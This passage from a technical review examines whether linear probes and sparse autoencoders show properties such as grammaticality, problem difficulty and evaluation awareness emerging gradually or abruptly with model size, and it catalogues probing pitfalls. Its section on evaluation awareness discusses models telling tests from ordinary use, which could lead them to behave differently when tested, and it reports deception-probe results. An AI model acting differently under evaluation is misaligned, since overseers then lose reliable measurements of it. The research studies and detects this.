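With trainable embeddings, even the smallest model beats its baseline by 12 points, and the advantage grows gradually with model size before levelling off at almost 19 points. In the stricter version, only the two larger of the four models show a significant gain, which looks like a threshold between 3.2 and 18.9 million parameters.

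Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the missing result in the small models to the test, because one adjustable token has to pass all the information about the task through only two or four layers. They also fitted probes to individual layers without changing any embeddings. The best layer scored 17, 22, 26 and 31 in order of model size, and they consider all four scores above chance. The apparent threshold therefore depends at least partly on how much of the input the researchers retrained.

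The flattening of probe scores at the largest model size is also uncertain. The largest model had fewer than two tokens of distinct text per parameter, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. Too little data or training time could explain the smaller gain.

The choice of summary score can make small models appear to represent semantic roles better than large ones. Griffiths and Musolesi divide the frozen model's gain over the baseline by the fully fine-tuned model's gain. This fraction falls from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.47 in the two largest. The frozen models improve throughout, but the fine-tuned models improve faster with size.

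### Problem difficulty from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed much larger models for problem difficulty, using problems from AMC (school mathematics competitions), Codeforces (programming contests) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). The difficulty ratings come from human competitors' results for AMC and Codeforces, and from language models' success rates for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on each layer at several token positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the best combination of layer and position for each model. The score is the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual difficulty on held-out problems, which is 1 if the probe puts them in exactly the right order.

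They fitted a power law to the gap between the score and 1:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. On AMC, a model ten times as large closes only about 10% of the remaining gap. The fit is also loose, since on a logarithmic scale model size explains 40% of the variation in the gap for AMC and 12% for GSM8K. The smallest models already score about 0.82 on AMC, and the best model, with 70 billion parameters, scores 0.88. If there is a size below which models don't represent difficulty linearly, it is smaller than any of the models tested.

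The study covers 60 models, but many are further-trained versions of one another, and all descend from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Llama 3. Its results for the instruction-tuned versions of two families look quite different:

| Model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
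| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.841 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.849 | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

In Llama, all three scores rise with each increase in model size. In Qwen2.5, the AMC score is flat from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the GSM8K score has no upward trend. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty ratings derived from language models scale poorly, which is true of Qwen2.5 but not of these four Llama models.

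Model size alone can't explain the apparent step in Qwen2.5's Codeforces scores between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Between those sizes, the score rises from 0.616 to 0.720 in the instruction-tuned models but falls from 0.630 to 0.592 in the base models.

Sampling error and the choice of layer could also affect the slope. With 500 problems per set, the sampling error in the AMC score is roughly 0.01, as large as many of the differences between model sizes. A larger model usually has more layers, so choosing the best layer gives it more chances to score well by luck. Lugoloobi and Russell also report no comparison with simple properties of the problem, such as its length, so it is unclear how much of a score of 0.82 depends on the model representing difficulty.

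### Evaluation awareness and the wording of prompts

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognizes tests could behave differently during them. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claimed that this ability increases with model size as a power law across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

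Chaudhary and colleagues built a direction in each layer from 203 pairs of contrasting prompts by subtracting the average activation for one side of the pairs from the average for the other. They then tested it on 400 labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other, which is 0.5 by chance. Their score was how far AUROC was from 0.5 in the best layer, so a direction that ranks the groups in reverse counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

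The evidence for a power law is weak. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent. It reports 15 models, but its main analysis lists ten: five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a curve within a family. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded Qwen2.5, whose scores did not rise with size, because they suspected its training data contained benchmark questions.

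Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen2.5 back in and tested more sizes per family. Two checks for memorization of the 400 prompts found no sign of it in any family, which weakens the case for the exclusion. Manek's scores come from the same dataset:

| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) |
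|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

Gemma 2's scores fall as the models get larger, and a model with 1 billion parameters has the highest score. Qwen2.5's scores have no overall trend. They rise across its three smallest models and fall sharply between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a study that tested only some of the sizes could report either a rise or a fall. With 400 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 0.02, so the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 is too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 14 and 32 billion parameters could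 be.

Manek puts more weight on the last column, where the best layer moves from late to early as models grow, and suggests that larger models may encode the test context earlier and more abstractly. There may be a simpler explanation for the two largest Qwen2.5 models. Their best layers are among the first few, where a model has done little more than look up its tokens, so the probe may be detecting vocabulary or layout.

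Noël tested how much the wording of the contrasting prompts matters by pairing six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. The task's text was identical in all 36 pairs. Noël built a direction from each pair and scored it on the same 400 prompts.

In four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 combinations of wordings and negative for 15. Three combinations with the same evaluation wording but different wordings for ordinary use gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A correlation over four models is normally weak evidence, but when Noël calculated the slopes separately on two halves of the test prompts, they agreed with a reliability of 0.87. Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.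 The sign of the correlation also changed with wording in six Qwen3 models and in four OLMo 2 models. The correlations found by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within the Qwen2.5 range, so the two studies could disagree because they used different prompts.

The probes may measure prompt format instead of awareness of being tested. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. Noël found that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this more directly on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats of matched length classified 94.5% of chat requests as evaluation when these were rewritten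 as benchmark questions. They classified none of the conversational test prompts as evaluation. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probes were responding to layout, not style.

When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten chats fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognized every conversational test prompt. This might mean the model represents evaluation separately from format. But those test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognize. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether sensitivity to format changes with size. If it does, measured evaluation awareness could rise or fall as models grow even when actual awareness stays the same.

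### Steps and slopes compared

The scores for the different properties aren't on a common scale, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

| Property | Models | Parameters | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 25 in five families | 14M to 14B | Slope, near its ceiling at the top; possible step above 14M |
| Semantic roles | 4 with one recipe | 0.4M to 57M | Slope that flattens; step in the stricter version |
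| Difficulty | 60, many related | 0.5B to 72B | Shallow slope in Llama; mostly flat in Qwen2.5 |
| Evaluation awareness, Chaudhary and colleagues | 15 reported, 10 listed | 0.27B to 70B | Slope |
| Evaluation awareness, Qwen2.5 | 6 | 0.5B to 32B | Rise, fall and partial recovery |
| Evaluation awareness, Gemma 2 | 3 | 2B to 27B | Decline |

The evidence for a slope is strongest for grammaticality, which was tested at the most model sizes and still shows the slope after controls for the most likely alternative explanations. The four models in the semantic-role study were trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain their slope. The Pythia models in the grammaticality study also share their training text, but Li and Kim calculate the correlation with size across all five model families, not for Pythia alone. Both possible steps occur far below 1 billion parameters,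 and the evidence for each comes from a single pair of neighbouring sizes. The table contains no good evidence of a step among models with billions of parameters.

The largest model in these studies has 72 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The gap between them and current frontier models can't be expressed as a single ratio. Chaudhary and colleagues note that several leading models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine their activations. Many also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, so their total size is hard to compare with that of an ordinary model. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters would be 14 times as large as the largest model probed for difficulty, about 70 times as large as the largest probed for grammaticality, and more than 17,000 times as large as the largest of the four probed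 for semantic roles.

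## How a probe can create or hide a threshold

To probe a set of models, a researcher chooses labelled texts, a token position, a layer, a type of probe, a score and usually a cut-off. Any of these choices can give large models an advantage over small ones, or the reverse, even if all the models encode the property equally well.

### Texts and tokens

The classes of text should differ only in the property under study. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a way to check this, using questions that call for three kinds of reasoning and come from three datasets. One probe predicts the kind of reasoning, and a second predicts the dataset. If the second does as well as the first, researchers can't tell whether the first detects reasoning or the format of the datasets. The paper also describes another check, in which researchers predict the activations from format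 features, such as the number of answer options, subtract the prediction and fit the probe again. But if each kind of reasoning comes from only one dataset, subtracting every linear trace of the dataset also subtracts every linear trace of the reasoning. As with evaluation awareness, sensitivity to format could change with model size, which would change the shape of the curve for "reasoning".

The test set also has to be large enough to detect a difference between models. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) compared probes for verb tense on BERT, an early transformer, and GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors. A test set of 1,024 items was too small to detect BERT's advantage reliably, but 4,096 were enough. Neighbouring sizes in one model family probably differ less than BERT and GloVe do, so comparing them would require more test items.

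Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. Many studies therefore probe the last token, but this can miss a property that a small model encodes clearly only at the word that reveals it. Averaging the activations over all tokens would include that word but would dilute its signal in a long text.

### Width and the number of examples

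A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the residual stream, so a wider model gives it more weights to fit. *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) lists comparing embeddings of different sizes among the key pitfalls.

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how large the effect can be. Take n points in d dimensions and give each the label 0 or 1. Assume the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Of the 2ⁿ possible labelings, a hyperplane can perfectly separate

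C(n, d) = 2 × [B(n−1, 0) + B(n−1, 1) + … + B(n−1, d)]

where B(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If n is at most d + 1, this sum equals 2ⁿ, so every labeling is separable. With 1,600 examples and a width of 4,096, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels at all, including random ones. At a width of 512, it can fit only about one labeling in 10⁴⁷.

The change from one case to the other is abrupt. A hyperplane can separate exactly half of the labelings when n = 2(d + 1), which for 1,600 examples means a width of 799. In the Pythia family, the 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768, and a probe on it could fit about 6% of labelings. The 410-million-parameter model has a width of 1,024, enough for practically all of them. A researcher who shuffled the labels and looked only at the training examples would see a "representation" of pure noise appear between these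 two sizes. (Real activations often lie close to a smaller subspace, so in practice the change would be less clean.)

Testing on new sentences removes this illusion, because a probe that has memorized random labels scores about 50% on them, whatever the width. Mass-mean probes are also much less flexible, since their direction comes from two averages. Li and Kim tested mass-mean probes on new sentences, so Cover's count doesn't undermine their grammaticality results.

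Held-out testing doesn't remove differences in how many examples a probe needs. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derived exact errors for linear regression on idealized Gaussian data. If the regression uses all d dimensions and has n labelled examples, the error on the training examples falls to zero once d exceeds n. The error on new examples includes a noise term proportional to

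min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|, where γ = d/n

which grows without limit as d approaches n. With 1,000 examples, this factor is 1.05 at width 512, about 42 at width 1,024 and 0.95 at width 2,048. An unregularized probe would do badly on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and better on models to either side. If the study began at 410 million parameters, the recovery at 1 billion would look like a threshold. The widest models have a different handicap, because with fewer examples than dimensions the regression can recover only part of the true direction.

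Penalizing large weights, as ridge regression does, lowers the peak. The best penalty depends on both width and the number of examples, so researchers should tune it for each model on data not used for the final score. They can also refit the probe with more and more examples. If the gap between two models closes, it was mostly due to a difference in how much data the probe needed.

Another remedy is to compress all activations to the same number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained its main probes on 64 such components, partly for this reason. Njaradi and colleagues tested compression on Pythia models with a probe for the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled reviews, models that had trained for longer benefited from stronger compression,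 but with much larger sets, little or no compression was best. When they repeated the experiment on nine datasets with the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models, they found no systematic dependence on model size. The danger from width is therefore clearer in theory than in their tests on real models, which covered only two sizes.

Compression can also create a threshold. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fitted deception probes to the first few principal components of four models. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

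| Parameters | 1 component | 3 components | 5 components | 50 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| 27B | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

With one component, the score rises with model size up to 12 billion parameters, and a cut-off of 0.75 would lead us to conclude that only the 12-billion-parameter model has the representation. With 50 components, all four sizes score almost perfectly. The paper takes the low one-component scores as evidence that the deception signal has many dimensions. But an ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.999 on the full activations. One direction is therefore enough for this dataset, though it isn't the direction of greatest variance.

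### Searching for the best layer

Many studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and the largest has 36. Suppose neither model encodes the property and there are 200 test statements, so each layer's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 6 layers would average about 54.5% and the best of 36 about 57.5%. The chance that at least one layer reaches 55% would be 43% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one.

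Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the bias is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. More test data also reduces it. With 2,000 statements, the chance that any of 36 layers reaches 55% by luck is below one in a thousand. The cleanest solution is to choose the layer on one set of examples and calculate the score on another. Researchers can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and compare the best real layer with the best shuffled one. Both methods preserve the legitimate advantage of a deep model that encodes the property better at one of its many layers.

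Fixing the layer in advance avoids the search but can underestimate what some models represent. The last layer mainly prepares the next-token prediction, so a property that was easy to read halfway through the model may be harder to read there. In Manek's study of evaluation awareness, the best layer of Qwen2.5 was almost the last at 3 billion parameters and almost the first at 14 billion. A final-layer probe would have been close to ideal for the smaller model but far from it for the larger one. The safest approach is to report probe performance at every layer of each model, with depth as a fraction of the total.

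### Scores and cut-offs

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with the right baseline. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), probes for Latin grammar averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common class gives 65%. A measure based on mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label, was close to zero.

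A cut-off turns a gradual rise in accuracy into an abrupt change from absent to present. Suppose a probe's average accuracy rises by exactly two points with each step up through six model sizes, and a property counts as present if accuracy is at least five points above chance. The last column assumes that the researcher tests many datasets, whose accuracies at each size are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of two points.

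| Size | Average accuracy | Verdict on the average | Datasets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | Absent | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | Absent | 7% |
| 3 | 54% | Absent | 31% |
| 4 | 56% | Present | 69% |
| 5 | 58% | Present | 93% |
| 6 (largest) | 60% | Present | 99% |

The pass/fail result changes between the third and fourth sizes, even though accuracy rises by only two points there, as it does at every other step. The share of datasets that pass changes less abruptly, but it still rises by 38 points at that step, compared with 6 points at the first and last steps. A cut-off helps rule out noise, but a claim about a threshold should be based on the accuracies themselves and should hold when the cut-off changes.

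### Encodings that a linear probe misses

A probe can also miss a property that a small model encodes. Suppose two coordinates of a model's activations are each either +1 or −1, and a statement is true when they have the same sign. The two coordinates determine whether the statement is true, but the true statements lie at two opposite corners of a square and the false ones at the other two. Both classes have the same average, so a mass-mean probe has no direction to use, and no straight line separates the classes. If a larger model multiplies the two coordinates and writes the result along a separate direction, a linear probe will detect whether statements are true only in the larger model.

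The usual test is to fit a small neural network to the same activations. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for space and time and found almost no difference from a linear probe, but results can differ for other properties. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed models for the proficiency of language learners who had written short essays. In three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the best layer's score was flat for linear regression (0.682, 0.672 and 0.677) and rose for a neural-network classifier (0.704, 0.734 and 0.740). The rise may come from larger models encoding more proficiency information in a nonlinear form, or from the classifier itself growing. Its hidden layer was as wide as the model's activations, so it had about 1 million weights between its input and hidden layer for the smallest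 model and 17 million for the largest. A fair comparison would also keep the size of the nonlinear probe fixed.

Some properties need several directions to represent them. If a model arranges the months of the year in a circle, any one direction gives similar values to some months that are far apart in the year, and separating them well takes a second direction. A probe with a single output would make this model look worse than a model that stores the months along a line.

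The same property can also lie along different directions in different models, so a probe from one model may fail on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes for whether an answer is correct. A probe trained on the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the next larger GPT-2, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on the larger model's own activations. The larger model's probe scored at chance on the smallest model. Fitting a linear map between the two models' activations first could help. In *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), such a map from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model explained 84% of the variance in the 410-million-parameter model's activations. The unexplained 16% could still contain the property, so fitting a new probe to each model is safer.

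### Control tasks and description length

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorize. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. Their control task assigns each word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can solve this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

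| Activations and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the neural-network probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural-network probe is far better at memorizing. Probes are more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2, where they barely beat probes on an untrained network that processes ELMo's word vectors with random weights. Yet layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes use word identity as a clue and that this clue is easier to find in layer 1.

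Comparing control scores across model sizes would show whether a wider model simply makes memorization easier. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is harder to interpret. If a larger model preserves word identity better and encodes parts of speech equally well, its selectivity falls even though it has lost no information about parts of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a similar difficulty. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on the control task, which made it appear unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information relevant to a random task, since they contain the identity of the word.

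Control tasks also need to attach their random labels to something that repeats. Words recur in new sentences, but most true and false statements occur only once, so a probe couldn't predict random labels for new statements. Researchers can instead attach the labels to a suspected shortcut, such as the topic or the template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for position in a chain of reasoning, because earlier positions were more often successful in its experiment. One control gave each position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

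Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

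L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples produces a short code.

Suppose that probes on two models reach the same accuracy after 1,600 true-or-false labels, and that each label takes one bit to encode until the probe becomes useful and 0.3 bits afterward. If the probe on one model becomes useful after 100 labels and the probe on the other after 800, the totals are 550 and 1,040 bits, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone. In Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task, but encoding the labels took 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for the control task. The code lengths also stayed stable across ten versions of the probe, while accuracy didn't.

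However, Voita and Titov tested stability across probes on one model, not across models of different widths. If a wide model's probe learns more slowly only because it has more weights to estimate, the description length will still be greater. Description length is therefore a reasonable way to compare how easily a given probe can extract a property from models of different sizes, but it doesn't separate the effect of width from the effect of what the model encodes.

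### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Shuffling the labels gives the score that a probe gets when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calculates significance as

p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null runs. With 20 runs, p can't fall below 0.048. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per word category at each of 32 checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so a result passed the 5% level only by beating all 20. Even then, 32 tests on pure noise would produce one or two passes on average, and a researcher who dated a structure from its first pass could date it far too early. That paper treats the test only as a check for confounds. It also shuffled labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type, which rules out those properties as explanations. An ordinary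 shuffle breaks every link between text and label, and so can't distinguish the property from something that accompanies it. It also doesn't correct for width, because on held-out data the shuffled score is about 50% in narrow and wide models alike.

An untrained model with the same width and depth but random weights is a stricter baseline, because whatever a probe finds in it can't come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fitted sentiment probes to BERT and to 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is in the token embeddings and survives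 processing by random layers.

The same paper probed the 160-million-parameter Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the original embeddings were passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, with a clear lead in the final layers. A curve of geographical knowledge against model size may therefore partly reflect the quality of the embeddings.

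Untrained baselines also differ between models, and subtracting them can change how the models rank. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three trained models and in versions of them with random weights. Mistral 7B had the highest trained score (0.844, against 0.801 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5), but also the highest random score (0.679, against 0.608 for Qwen). Training therefore added more in the smaller Qwen model. The paper used only one random initialization per model, so this reversal is only suggestive.

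Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) ran the most extensive test of width as a confound in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, predicting human data instead of properties of text. They fitted linear regressions from the activations of Pythia models, at four relative depths, to reading times and brain scans. Predictions improved with model size, but on four of the five datasets they also improved with size at every depth in untrained models. A wide random network provides many mixtures of the recent words, and some will correlate with the data. When Lin and colleagues subtracted the untrained score from the trained one, the difference shrank significantly with size in 14 of 20 comparisons. On three datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

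Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with ridge regression and got the same pattern. Subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's has a weakness, since the two models may capture overlapping information, and a high untrained score leaves less room for improvement. Lin and colleagues checked for this ceiling effect on two datasets and considered it an unlikely explanation. They also cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who controlled for width by selecting the same number of units from every model and found neither a rise nor a fall with size. The two controls produce different trends, but the original improvement disappears under both.

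### Testing on new data

A probe that detects a general property should also work on texts from a different source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, graded from beginner to advanced. They first tested their probes on held-out essays from the same collections, then trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth. The score measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect grading, and is averaged here over five types of probe. The three Qwen3 models have the same architecture and training data.

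| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections, best layer | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Familiar collections, average layer | 0.626 | 0.661 | 0.643 |
| New collection, best layer | 0.427 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| New collection, average layer | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.352 |

On familiar collections, the best layer scores higher in larger models. On new ones, scores drop sharply for every model, and size appears to help or hurt depending on how one summarizes the layers. The best layer also changes irregularly, and the improvement from 4 to 8 billion parameters is negligible. A classifier using only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones. On new collections, the largest model's average layer scores barely higher than this classifier.

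The decline in the last row comes from one type of probe, linear regression, whose average over layers on new collections fell from 0.401 to 0.323 to 0.248 as the models grew. Without it, the row would be nearly flat, at 0.380, 0.384 and 0.379. The width effect that Njaradi and colleagues describe could explain the drop. There were about 4,800 training essays and the 8-billion-parameter model has a width of 4,096, which is close to the point where an unregularized regression is least reliable. The study's two other models of that width also had the lowest layer averages for linear regression on familiar collections, below all the narrower models. If this explanation is right, a stronger penalty on large weights should remove most of the decline.

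A probe can fail on new data even if the model has the property. The nine collections define proficiency differently. Some grades come from examiners, some from the course a student attended, and some from volunteers who ranked pairs of essays. Even a probe for a perfectly general sense of proficiency would not match some of these grades. These inconsistencies lower the scores of all three models and make small differences between them harder to detect.

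## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features across model sizes

A linear probe can only test for properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and some researchers have used one to claim that subject areas become visible only above a certain model size. But the autoencoder's dictionary is also limited in size, so it can lack a concept that the model represents.

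### Training and labelling a dictionary

Take the activation x at one layer and one token position, a vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into n scores, one per unit, where n is usually many times d. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that unit's direction and adds up the results. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, only the k highest scores survive:

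z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction. Training adjusts the two matrices and the vector b until the reconstruction x̂ is as close to x as possible. Older designs keep every positive score but add a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, which pushes most scores to zero. Neither version trains units to match human concepts. Researchers hope the units will match concepts anyway, because a few directions should reconstruct an activation best if they are the ones the model combined to form it.

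To label a unit, researchers show a language model texts that activate the unit and ask for a description. They then give a language model the description and new texts, and ask it to predict which of these texts activate the unit. The unit's interpretability score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good description. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated score that Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 highly rated an explanation covering every use of "stop". According to Gao and colleagues, this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose units are more specific. An average score also doesn't measure how many of the model's concepts the dictionary covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported consistent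 scores across dictionary sizes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but the larger dictionaries could still have covered more concepts.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size the company has not published. They counted a dictionary unit as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

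| Units in the dictionary | Dead units | Units in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many units as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many in use. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a unit for it. They describe even their largest collection of features as incomplete.

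Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of how a feature's frequency affects whether a sparse autoencoder learns it. In the model, each feature is either present or absent, and one unit is enough to reconstruct it. A unit then lowers the average loss in proportion to how often its feature occurs, so the best dictionary of N units covers the N most common features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the remaining loss falls smoothly, as N^−α, even though each feature enters the dictionary abruptly, when N reaches its rank.

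The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can make a feature seem to appear only in larger models when smaller ones represent it too. Researchers often make the dictionary a fixed multiple of the model's width. With 64 units per dimension, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gets 32,768 units and the 6.9-billion-parameter model gets 262,144. If both models represent a concept that ranks 100,000th by frequency, only the larger model's dictionary will include it. Giving both models the same number of units doesn't solve the problem. The larger model may represent many more features, so the same concept could rank 50,000th in the small model and 150,000th in the large one. A dictionary of 100,000 units would then include it only for the small model.

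Gao and colleagues tested the effect of model size on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active units per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. For GPT-4 itself, their fitted formula at k = 32 works out to

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where L is the error as a fraction of what one would get by always predicting the average activation. A dictionary of 131,000 units would leave an error of about 0.42, and one of 16 million about 0.30. However large the dictionary, the error would not fall below 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder may be noise or some other kind of structure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-unit dictionary, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.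 So a concept's absence from even this dictionary is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks it.

The formula's error floor depends on k, the number of autoencoder units active at each token, and this complicates comparisons between models. If a larger model combines more features at each token, limiting the autoencoder to 32 active units leaves out more of what the model represents.

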